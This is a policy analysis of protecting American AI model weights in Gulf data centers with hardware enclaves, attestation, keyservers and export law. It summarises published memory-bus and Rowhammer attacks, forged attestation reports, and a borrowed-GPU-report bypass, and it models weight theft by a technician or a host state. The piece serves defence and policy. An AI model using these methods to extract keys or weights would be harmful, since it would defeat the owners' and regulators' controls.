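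KU Leuven said its module bypassed the strongest defenses and extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers. WireTap's interposer is passive, meaning it records traffic without changing it, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the WireTap team extracted the signing key within 45 minutes.

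TEE.fail matters most for a new Gulf site because Intel's TDX, one of the two enclaves that Nvidia supports alongside its Blackwell GPUs, runs on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) listed the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date, so a keyserver that required the latest patches would still have accepted it.

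Chuang and colleagues also showed that a laboratory could lose its secrets even if the signing keys were safe. They extracted a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain service, and used it to get the master key for the whole network. An enclave in Abu Dhabi would also hold a private key, which decrypts the message containing the weights key.

The TEE.fail attack extracted private keys from encryption software running in a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a device on the memory bus.

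### What happened to GPU attestation

TEE.fail got around Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a GPU. Nvidia's attestation report was not tied to the virtual machine using the GPU, so the researchers could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. They also forged an Intel report, then ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool outside any enclave while both checks passed. Goodin listed the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the chips with Nvidia's protection.

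A laboratory should therefore require reports from the specific GPUs it knows are in a given server. That would stop a thief from using a GPU elsewhere, but it would not stop a host operator from passing along a report from the real GPU in the same building while a fake enclave in the processor collected the key to the model weights.

Sending the weights key straight to the GPU would be a better defense because the key would bypass the processor's memory. But the processor also controls what the GPU runs, so a malicious program could make the GPU copy the weights out unless the GPU itself rejected unapproved programs. Blackwell relies on the processor's enclave to check programs, so this defense probably has to wait for later chips.

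### Attacks published in 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server chip. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited weak access controls on its fuses to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. As the title suggests, a chip can prove that it has the latest firmware and still be insecure. A Gulf license could exclude Milan, but the result is still a warning about relying on physical security, because a host operator could carry out the attack without opening the server.

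Other researchers have tampered with GPU memory using Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory rows. *GPUBreach* (2026) used it to gain higher privileges on GPUs, and *GPUThor* (2026) made it work on GPUs whose memory has error correction, which normally repairs flipped bits. These attacks run as software and need no probe. A host operator would gain most from them if they also worked against a GPU in confidential mode.

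Nobody seems to have published a physical attack that reads the memory inside an AI GPU's package, or a test of memory-bus attacks on Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. That is mildly encouraging, but researchers have had much less time to study those machines than Intel and AMD servers.

### What a stolen signing key allows

Chuang and colleagues used an Intel key they had stolen to sign any attestation report they chose, on any computer, including one with no enclave. A keyserver with inadequate checks would respond to such a report by sending the key that decrypts the model weights.

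A thief could buy a secondhand server of the same type, attack it in another country and forge attestation reports from there. The seals and cameras in the Abu Dhabi hall would show no sign of the attack.

The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a connection that the keyserver accepts. The forgery is therefore more dangerous if used by the host operator, who has both, than by an outsider, who would have to hack the site or recruit someone there.

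Export policy has to account for these attacks because an American official checking from Virginia would see a valid signature, approved software and a genuine chip type, none of which would prove that an enclave existed. Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

A stolen key has limited reach, though, because the chip maker's certificate ties each signing key to the identity number of the chip it came from (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). A thief who forges a report can lie about the software but not about which chip's key signed it. A keyserver that accepts only chips on its own list would reject a report signed with a key taken from a secondhand server.

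### The chip makers' replies

Intel said, as it had in 2021, that it does not promise its encryption will protect memory from physical attacks. It also said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. It kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations, for the same reason. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

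These replies are defensible for an ordinary cloud, where the customer trusts Microsoft or Google to guard the building. They are a problem for the Gulf proposals, because the vendors rely on the host operator for the protection that the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. A license that required "confidential computing" as the vendors define it would not cover attacks by the host operator, the attacker Washington is worried about.

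Marketing has obscured this point. Goodin found Nvidia claiming protection against cloud providers "or anyone with physical access to the servers". HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, told him that customers should stop expecting enclaves to give them privacy in untrusted data centers.

Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update can repair its memory encryption. Intel spokesman Jerry Bryant said fuller protection would significantly raise the cost of owning servers. Sakurai judged that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

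Intel's newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and BIS or a laboratory could require it. Intel warns that the mode involves a trade-off with features that keep servers reliable. The mode also might not stop TEE.fail, which records memory traffic without altering it.

TEE.fail suggests adding a changing counter to sensitive data before the processor encrypts it, so that the same value never produces the same ciphertext twice. It proposes one 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data, which doubles the space the data take up. This adds only 32 bytes to a 32-byte key, but a terabyte to a terabyte of weights. A laboratory could protect keys in its own program this way, but it would depend on Intel to do the same for the software that signs attestation reports.

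### Lists, revocation and checks tied to a site

The main change since the attacks is an effort to prove who owns a machine. Intel calls its version Platform Ownership Endorsements. An Intel draft from July 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, later announced the first version of a tool that extracts machines' identities for this purpose.

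Some enclave users had moved faster. After WireTap, Secret Network limited itself to an approved list of known machines and stopped accepting new ones.

Intel advises that owners can show which platforms they control "and thereby their physical protection". That makes sense if the owner is Google. If the owner is G42, the endorsement would only confirm that the server belongs to G42. An American laboratory would already know that, and would want an enclave for that reason. Sakurai's design has the same acknowledged limit, since it assumes that an attacker cannot physically reach the listed machines.

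Sakurai's version is more useful than Intel's for a Gulf license in one respect, because any organization can issue certificates for Intel, AMD or Arm chips. An American laboratory could record each server's chip number before it leaves the United States and sign the list. Checking a machine against the list took a few milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The list would block the use of keys stolen elsewhere, and the host operator could not add a machine without the laboratory's approval.

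The list would identify the processor but not the parts around it, so a server with an unauthorized device on its memory slots would still have the right chip number.

A laboratory can also remove a machine from its own list without waiting for the chip maker, which Sakurai considers faster than the usual route. A customer posting as Elod on Intel's forum asked what Intel supports after a platform's key is stolen, how long recovery takes and when verifiers would start rejecting that key. BIS should get Intel's answers in writing before relying on revocation in a license.

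Revocation only works once somebody knows about the theft, and copying a key leaves the original in place and the server running normally. The keyserver might detect two machines reporting the same chip number, but a careful host would send its forged report when the real server was due to restart.

Site-based checks are meant to prove where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Filip Rezabek and colleagues, links the processor's report to a separate security chip in the host computer, and the cloud provider vouches for that chip. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes this as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip manufacturer and one from the data center operator. In Abu Dhabi, the operator is the party under suspicion. The check would pass even if the operator attacked the server, because the server would still be in the right building.

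The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group, has an approach that would adapt better to a Gulf site. Its independent members keep a shared public register of chips and their locations, and they add a machine only by majority vote. The evidence can include tamper-evident radio tags and members seeing the machine in person. An American laboratory, a chip maker and an outside auditor could do the same in the Gulf, although their visit would show only that the server was untouched on that day.

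### A technician with an hour

Suppose a technician in the server hall wants to steal an American AI model for a foreign buyer, against his employer's wishes, and has one undisturbed hour. One version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and Goodin described the attack as taking three minutes. WireTap took up to 45 minutes. Both times come from researchers who had prepared thoroughly, and a technician would need to practice on the same model of server first.

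The technician would also need control of the operating system, which someone who replaces failed parts may not have. He would normally have to shut the server down to fit the device, so the keyserver would detect an unplanned restart. He would then need to get the encrypted weights out of the building. The model's size makes that harder for him because, unlike his employer, he doesn't already have a copy he can move freely.

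G42 could make each step of the attack harder by giving hardware access, administrator passwords and access to the stored weights to different people. Guards could search bags, and locked racks would use up some of the attacker's limited time. The laboratory could withhold keys from any server that had restarted without explanation until someone inspected it. That would be tedious at a large site, where hardware fails daily, but the laboratory could limit the rule to servers whose cases had been opened.

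Speed of response matters more than camera quality. The attacker can remove the device once the attack has succeeded, so footage reviewed a week later would only show how the laboratory lost its model. A seal that triggers an immediate alarm when broken gives the laboratory a chance to remove that server from its list before the thief uses the key.

These measures could make the technician's theft quite unlikely. They resemble the controls G42 says it already has, and G42 has good reason to enforce them against its own staff.

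### A state that owns the building

Suppose the Emirati government wants the model and G42 cooperates, or has no choice. There is no public evidence that the government plans to take it. The government could have a team practice on spare servers for a year. The team wouldn't need equipment that fits in a briefcase, and G42's administrators already control the operating system. The parts for TEE.fail cost less than four percent of the price Reuters estimated for one of the GB300 chips that Commerce approved in November 2025.

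| Control | Against the technician | Against the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and bag searches | Strong, if they are thorough | None, because the guards answer to the host |
| Cameras | Strong, if someone responds at once | Weak; a feed to the United States helps only if the host can't stage or interrupt it unnoticed |
| Seals | Reveal an opened server in time to revoke it | Weak, since the host can practice on spare seals and explain broken ones as repairs |
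| American staff in the hall | Strong | Make secret tampering difficult, but cannot resist the police |
| Chip list signed in the United States | Blocks keys from servers elsewhere | Forces the state to attack a server on the list |

Random inspections add less than one might expect. If a laboratory runs its model on 1,000 servers, the state has to attack only one. Inspectors who open 50 of them at random would have this chance of picking the right one:

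50 ÷ 1,000 = 5 percent

Even then, they would have to notice something. The host could have removed the device weeks earlier and replaced the seal.

American staff are the only control in the table that puts someone who does not work for the host next to the machines. Keeping two people in a hall at all times takes more of them than it sounds:

2 people × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each = 8.4 people

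Allowing for holidays and illness, each hall would need about ten people, a small expense compared with the chips. They would live in Abu Dhabi under Emirati law, on visas the government can cancel.

American staff on site are valuable because a forged report is useful only while the laboratory is still answering requests from the site. If the police escorted the Americans out, the laboratory could immediately stop releasing keys, and even a perfect forgery would then get no reply. The laboratory would also want the program on running servers to check in every few hours and erase the key if it got no answer. With staff in the hall and short check-in intervals, the state would have to either steal the model secretly while Americans were present or seize machines that would soon hold nothing it could read.

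The plan fails if someone tampers with a server before the Americans first see it. Customs officers or warehouse staff could hold a shipment for a few days and copy a signing key. The server would then arrive with nothing attached to it, so no inspection would find anything wrong. American staff would have to accompany the servers from the factory or, failing that, reset each machine's attestation keys when it arrived. Sakurai mentions a factory reset in Intel's SGX that an owner could use for this, and BIS would need to ensure that an American performed it.

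## The Chip Security Act and the resistance of chip vendors and host states

Signed lists of processors, key resets on arrival and similar safeguards require Americans to keep some control over hardware after a foreign company buys it. Since May 2025, members of Congress have tried to write a modest version of that control into law through the Chip Security Act. The bill would make the Commerce Department require proof that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another barred country. It does not mention enclaves or encryption keys, but trade groups have fought it, and many of their arguments would come up again if Washington required enclaves in the Gulf.

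### What the bill would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the House version, and Senator Tom Cotton leads a companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification in advanced AI chips before export. Commerce would also have had to study further mechanisms within a year and require any it judged appropriate within two more years.

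The second stage could have led to enclaves, because its study had to consider ways to prevent unauthorized "use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and anything else that served a national security objective the Commerce Secretary thought appropriate. A Secretary worried about stolen model weights could have argued that confidential computing qualified.

Huizenga's later versions were looser. An amendment he drafted in August 2025 gave Commerce a year to impose location verification. In June 2026 he offered a longer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), apparently for the annual defense bill.

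| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification in the chip | Site audits, a company's certification, location pings, or another method Commerce accepts |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year; covers checking workloads and altering smuggled chips | Due in two years; names neither |
| Mechanisms the study supports | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them |
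| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden American competitiveness |

In the 2026 blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, calculated that stronger mechanisms might not be mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objected that the audits are only "periodic", so an operator could learn when to expect them.

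The June text also excludes central processors, which the 2025 memory-bus attacks broke. Commerce would therefore have trouble using this law to require a complete enclave, let alone a stronger one.

The Act would restore a federal security requirement for G42's new chips, because it covers advanced chips going to any foreign country and makes no exception for the license-free shipments that BIS allowed in July 2026. The requirement could be as light as an occasional inventory, because Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and company. An American operator such as Microsoft could just certify that it controls and accounts for all its chips. If G42 became an American company, as BIS has suggested it should, it might qualify for the same treatment.

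### From a unanimous committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. Supporters pointed to smuggling cases. Earlier that month, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

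A unanimous committee vote did not guarantee passage. The year before, Nvidia, with White House backing, had lobbied to remove from the defense bill a measure giving American buyers first claim on AI chips. The measure had bipartisan support, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

Nvidia lost much of its influence in November 2026, after The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed an executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company, Megaspeed, was a large Nvidia customer already facing smuggling allegations. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang resigned and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy, and that Nvidia has found no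 proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include the Act and two other chip bills in the final defense package, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

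If the Act became law at the end of December, Commerce's first report on suitable mechanisms would be due in late July 2027. G42's authorization expires on April 6, so BIS would have to decide on G42 without the report.

### How a chip can show where it is

The strictest of the listed options is a ping. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. At the speed of light in fiber, the delay sets a maximum distance:

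0.8 milliseconds × 200 kilometers per millisecond ÷ 2 = 80 kilometers

That is about 50 miles, the precision claimed in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, supports the bill. Detecting smuggling takes much less precision. A GPU moved from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, roughly 6,000 kilometers away, would need at least 60 milliseconds to respond to a landmark server in Abu Dhabi. The chip also takes time to sign its response, but a check could allow for that.

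CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* doubts that such checks would work against a state, warning that smugglers could fool them with proxies, private networks or artificial delays. The objection is good against a system that infers location from a network address, but weaker against a timed, signed reply, because added delay can only make a chip seem farther away. To make a chip seem closer, a thief would have to extract the GPU's signing key and leave a copy near the landmark.

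In the TEE.fail attack, a borrowed GPU report passed Nvidia's check. Such a report would not defeat a location check, which establishes only where a particular GPU is. Location verification should therefore be more resistant to the 2025 attacks than enclave attestation is. In the Gulf, the landmark would have to be at a site where the host operator could not tamper with its clock, such as one run by an American cloud company.

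CSIS also points out that a chip's location is weak evidence of how it is used, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

Cost is a weaker objection. CSIS estimated that Nvidia would need a firmware update costing less than $1 million and 100 to 500 landmarks costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It put the cost of designing one leading AI chip at more than $500 million.

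### Nvidia, China and the word "backdoor"

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their users' location or be shut down remotely. Congress had not yet required either capability, and Nvidia denied the claims. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that Nvidia's chips had backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely) and opposed adding them.

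Reber argued against "hard-coded" controls, which differ from a location check that the chip's owner installs as software. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software features "controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors, and that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that of course they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

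Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). An open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a service Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the software also uses attestation to confirm that the parts are genuine and correctly configured, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

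So an American company will check signed reports from GPUs in foreign data centers, which is part of what the three-part condition asks for. G42's cloud business would presumably count as a neocloud. But Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company disclosed no penalty for refusing. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, only about a fifth of what the UAE alone was reportedly going to import in one year.

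The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts voluntary tools but opposes mandates. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that required controls would bolster Beijing's claims about backdoors and deter friendly buyers, who might fear that the United States is unreliable and would use the controls against them. ITIF would instead make turning on voluntary location verification a license condition for buyers in countries of concern.

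Beijing made its accusation when no mandate was in place, so avoiding one would not end the dispute. But a law would make the accusation easier for other governments to believe. ITIF's alternative is similar in form to the three-part condition, since both attach a security feature to a particular buyer's license and leave other buyers' chips unchanged.

### Sovereignty and trust

TechNet, an association of American technology companies, argues that foreign governments could see remote checks as giving Washington continuing visibility into systems inside their borders, and might respond by requiring local alternatives even if nobody looked at users' data. TechNet is predicting how these governments would react and quotes none of them. Its members would also bear the cost of the rules.

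CSIS offers evidence from other industries. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of worries that its software gives America control over it. In the 1990s the National Security Agency backed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain. Foreign firms promoted the privacy of their rival products, and American companies lost business. CSIS would prefer more BIS investigators, a technical review by NIST, and rewards for buyers who volunteer for checks.

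The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check reads no data and does not disable the chip, wherever it is. The check would extend the attestation that Nvidia already markets for confidential computing, so it would need no new hardware. Isolated sites could use audits instead. These points answer the Clipper comparison well, since nobody would hold a key to anyone's messages.

Two of the fund's assurances go further than the June text. The fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but the text only bars interpreting the Act as an order to require them, and a separate clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The fund also expects companies to keep the location data unless they find a problem, but the bill would let Commerce maintain a record of each chip's location and current user and demand the information needed for it. A foreign government worried about American visibility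 can find support for that worry in the bill.

Foster has given critics another reason to expect stronger controls later. He told MIT Technology Review that he plans a bill requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a system that would verify the license before a chip could connect. His party takes control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

### Which objections apply to enclaves

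Some of these objections apply with more force to enclaves with American-held keys than to location checks, and others with less.

| Objection | Location checks | Enclaves with American-held keys |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden access to users' data | Weak; the check reads no data | Weak if the keys open only the model's weights |
| Remote shutdown | Weak; the chip keeps running | Strong for the model, which cannot restart without a key; the chip keeps running |
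| American visibility into local systems | Moderate; Washington could learn where chips are and who uses them | Stronger; the verifier also learns what software a server runs |
| Isolated sites | Audits can replace the ping | Strong; each restart needs a reply from the keyserver |
| Unproven technology | Weak, now that Nvidia requires a version of it | Weak for speed on one server, strong for resistance to physical attack |
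| Lost customers | Could affect every foreign buyer | Affects only sites that host closed American models |

The objection about remote shutdown matters most to a host state. Under the Act, an Emirati ministry could ignore a failed location check and its chips would keep working. The three-part condition would let Washington order a laboratory to withhold a model's key. Congress's assurance about kill switches would not help the ministry, because it concerns whether chips function, and withholding a key does not damage the chip.

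Supporters of the condition would have to defend this power openly. Their best argument is that the laboratory is withholding its own property, as any software company can when a subscription ends. The Clipper chip was different because the government could get keys to other people's conversations. That distinction would disappear if a government agency ran the keyserver, or if the keyserver also held the keys to a Saudi hospital's records.

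There is no equally good answer for isolated sites. An Emirati defense agency might want to run an American model on a network with no outside connection. The Act's drafters could offer such a site an audit, but an audit cannot supply the key needed to decrypt the weights each time a server starts. The laboratory would have to keep a key on site, accept occasional connections, or refuse the customer.

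Vendors would probably resist enclaves less than they resisted tracking, because they already sell confidential computing and a license that required it would bring them customers. They would start to resist if BIS asked them to guarantee that the enclave is secure against the data center's owner, because Intel and AMD have declined to protect their processors against physical attacks. A requirement for sealed or redesigned hardware would also revive CSIS's complaint about the Act's original six-month deadline, since major chip changes usually take two to three years.

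### What host states can bargain with

Governments differ in how much they can do about terms they dislike. China can summon a vendor, discourage its own companies from buying, and point them to domestic chips. Countries reconsidering the F-35 could look at other fighters. CSIS thinks chip firms in Europe and Israel might similarly gain customers, but none of them sells AI chips on Nvidia's scale.

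Malaysia is in a weaker position. BIS's November rule names it, along with Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers who need permission for each shipment have little reason to oppose a location check. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the rules could be "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved.

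The UAE has more to offer Washington, including money, electricity and sites that American companies want. The July rule is good evidence of its bargaining power. If the Chip Security Act passes, the clauses that let Commerce vary its rules by country and company would give Emirati negotiators another chance to bargain. Saudi Arabia has money and ambitions too, but Humain still needs a license for each purchase.

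The Emiratis seem unlikely to resist location checks. In February 2026, G42 announced its own plan to verify the location of its American chips, nine months before Nvidia made a version of these checks compulsory for neoclouds. Proving that its chips are still in Abu Dhabi helps G42 buy more of them and requires it to give up very little control.

American-held encryption keys would be a greater burden on the UAE, and they conflict with what American companies have been selling in the region. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared in Dubai with the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, and said that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to Nvidia's account of the event. An Emirati official who agreed could fairly ask why a model serving the country's ministries should depend on a key server in the United States.

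The Act suggests one way to make such a demand acceptable. Under the June text, Commerce would be asked to recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms, to reward buyers for accepting them. BIS could similarly offer G42 more chips or a longer approval in return for enclaves and American-held keys.

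## Confidential computing sold to host states as protection from Washington

If the keys were held in the United States, Washington could cut a Gulf ministry off from a model it relies on. For several years, companies have sold Gulf governments encryption meant to guard against that kind of American control. Many of these products use the same enclaves and attestation reports as the three-part condition, but the customer, or a local company acting for it, holds the keys.

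### The fear of American orders

Much of the fear concerns the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators with a valid warrant or similar order demand data from a provider under American jurisdiction, even if the servers are abroad. A Saudi ministry that keeps its records with Google in Dammam can therefore satisfy Saudi storage rules and still have its data subject to American court orders. In a white paper promoting its sovereign cloud, Google (2025) listed the Act among the reasons customers hesitate to use foreign clouds, along with dependence on a few American providers and the risk of losing service in a political crisis.

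The Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt the data it hands over. If only the customer holds the key, an order to Google or Microsoft yields ciphertext, and this protection is the main selling point of customer-held keys.

AI use creates a new kind of record that investigators can demand. An oil company that optimizes its trading with a foreign-run model reveals its production forecasts and hedging strategy in its prompts, and a ministry that uses one for scenario planning reveals which contingencies it is preparing for. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues that American legal process can reach logs of these prompts wherever the servers are, if the operator is headquartered in the United States. No Gulf state has publicly identified this as a risk, so analysts and vendors may be more concerned about it than ministers are.

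Gulf businesses also fear losing access. Bilal Abu-Ghazaleh, whose company 1001 sells AI systems to airports and energy companies, warned in Entrepreneur Middle East's *Who Owns What AI Learns?* that foreign AI can be "switched off by someone outside the country". He profits from that fear, but Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, after a letter from the Commerce Department, shows that the fear is reasonable.

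Eric Leandri, chief executive of the Emirati company Aleria, told The National that about 30 percent of digital activity, such as health care, finance and government work, needs local control. Aleria nevertheless plans to put 8,640 Nvidia chips in the United States, where American courts have the most direct reach.

### Customer-held keys in Abu Dhabi and Dammam

Core42's Sovereign Public Cloud runs on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure in the UAE. Core42 adds software called Insight, which checks customers' settings against more than 200 technical controls. Core42 says the platform also includes Azure's confidential computing and customer-managed keys stored in an external hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device). More than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities used the platform by October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE government AI drive raises focus on sovereign cloud security*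 (2026).

Core42 recommends this service, which uses enclaves on Azure, for open and confidential data. It directs customers with secret data, including the state's most sensitive files, to its private cloud.

The protection depends partly on who controls the key device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned model owners against relying on a key service that someone else runs, and the same reasoning applies to a ministry's data. Core42 lists both external modules and modules that Azure manages, so a ministry would need to check which kind holds its keys.

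Core42's growing presence in the United States makes this harder. EnterpriseAM reported that Core42 is expanding a data center site in New York and has leased capacity in Minneapolis, which may already give American courts some authority over it. BIS does not require G42 and Core42 to become American companies, but if they have not done so by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their license-free access to chips. If they did become American, an American order could reach any keys that Core42 kept for an Emirati ministry, so the ministry would be safer holding the keys itself.

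Google's Saudi partner, CNTXT, operates a key manager outside Google's infrastructure, according to *Google Cloud expands services in Saudi Arabia* (Ramamoorthy and Almadi, 2024). Google must give a reason each time it needs a key, and the customer can refuse, even if the reason is a foreign legal demand. Google Cloud's *Dammam region access* still listed the service in August 2026.

These keys protect stored data, but Google's machines hold the data unencrypted while a program works on it, unless the customer also uses confidential computing, which Google sells alongside the external keys. Google's own systems also supply the stated reason for a key request, so the Saudi operator has to trust Google to be honest about it. An attestation report would be better evidence because the chip signs it. A Saudi hospital that escapes an American order this way depends instead on Saudi companies, which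 must obey Saudi orders.

### The planned facility in Qatar

In December 2025 AILO AI, a European data center developer, and MBK Holding, a Qatari investment firm, announced what they called Qatar's and Europe's first "Confidential AI Factories". Their first customer would be OLLM, which sells access to AI models with added privacy protections. According to MPost's *AILO AI And MBK Holding To Establish Qatar’s First Confidential AI Factory* (2025), OLLM would take 12 megawatts in a first phase valued at $183 million and could expand to 35 megawatts. A second phase would bring sites in Norway and Qatar to 100 megawatts for about $1.5 billion. OLLM's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, promised "provable privacy at scale" on chips from suppliers such as Nvidia.

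The companies had signed only a memorandum of understanding. Two months later, AILO AI (2026) announced a project in Jordan with a different partner and customers but the same 35 megawatts, $183 million and $1.5 billion. It also reused parts of the executives' quotations almost word for word. In the first announcement, the $183 million was for 12 megawatts, or about $15 million per megawatt, but in the second it was the value of up to 35 megawatts, or about $5 million per megawatt. AILO AI listed Qatar as part of its pipeline. The Qatari project may still be real, but its published figures are poor evidence of what anyone will build.

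Neither announcement explains who would hold the keys or approve the software. Without that information, a customer cannot tell whether the enclaves would protect it from the Qatari owner, an American supplier, or both.

### OPAQUE's purchase from Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi also develops this kind of technology. In May 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential AI company in San Francisco, bought cryptographic tools from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi. A TII spokesperson put the price in the "multi-million-dollar range" but would not give the exact value or the deal's structure, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi sees returns from major tech investments* (2026).

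OPAQUE said its existing platform uses enclaves and attestation to keep customers' data hidden even from OPAQUE, the vendor, so national AI programs can use it without giving up control of data on their own soil. CXO Insight Middle East's *OPAQUE acquires Abu Dhabi-developed cryptographic AI technology from TII* (2026) reported that OPAQUE's customers include Anthropic. The companies did not explain what Anthropic uses the platform for.

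The purchased tools use two methods that can work without enclaves. Multi-party computation splits data among several computers so that none of them holds a readable copy. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. With either method, a device on one server's memory bus would capture only fragments or ciphertext.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic ruled out computing on encrypted numbers for large models because it is far too slow. OPAQUE said the tools had already worked in real use, and TII said it had tested the approach on large language models, but their announcement included no speed figures.

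Homomorphic encryption also usually encrypts only the customer's data and leaves the model's weights readable on the server. In Abu Dhabi, that would protect a foreign customer's data from G42 but leave an American laboratory's weights exposed to it. Encrypting the weights too is possible in principle but requires more computation.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where a foreign state's law applies to the data. Estonia agreed in 2017 to keep copies of essential state records in Luxembourg under such an arrangement. Saudi Arabia proposed a commercial version in April 2025, when it opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law.

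Saudi Arabia's draft AI law describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use. An extended hub would also host foreign systems under an agreement between governments. In a virtual hub, an approved service provider would host customers' data under the law of each customer's own country. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* explained that the foreign state's authorities would have powers of investigation and enforcement over that data. The draft had not become law as of May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

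Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts and industry insiders also expected the law to help the kingdom get American chips, because foreign operators would have embassy status there.

An American laboratory that rented space in a virtual hub could keep its weights in Riyadh under American law. A Saudi court would have less authority to order their release than under an ordinary lease, but a technician could still open the server. The Saudi government could also revoke an approval to protect national interests or because of a diplomatic dispute, which is when the laboratory would most need the legal protection.

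The American hub would not protect a Saudi ministry from the CLOUD Act, because placing the ministry's records under American law would strengthen Washington's claim to them. The ministry would want its own data under Saudi law and the laboratory's weights under American law, even when one program uses both.

### One program, two keys

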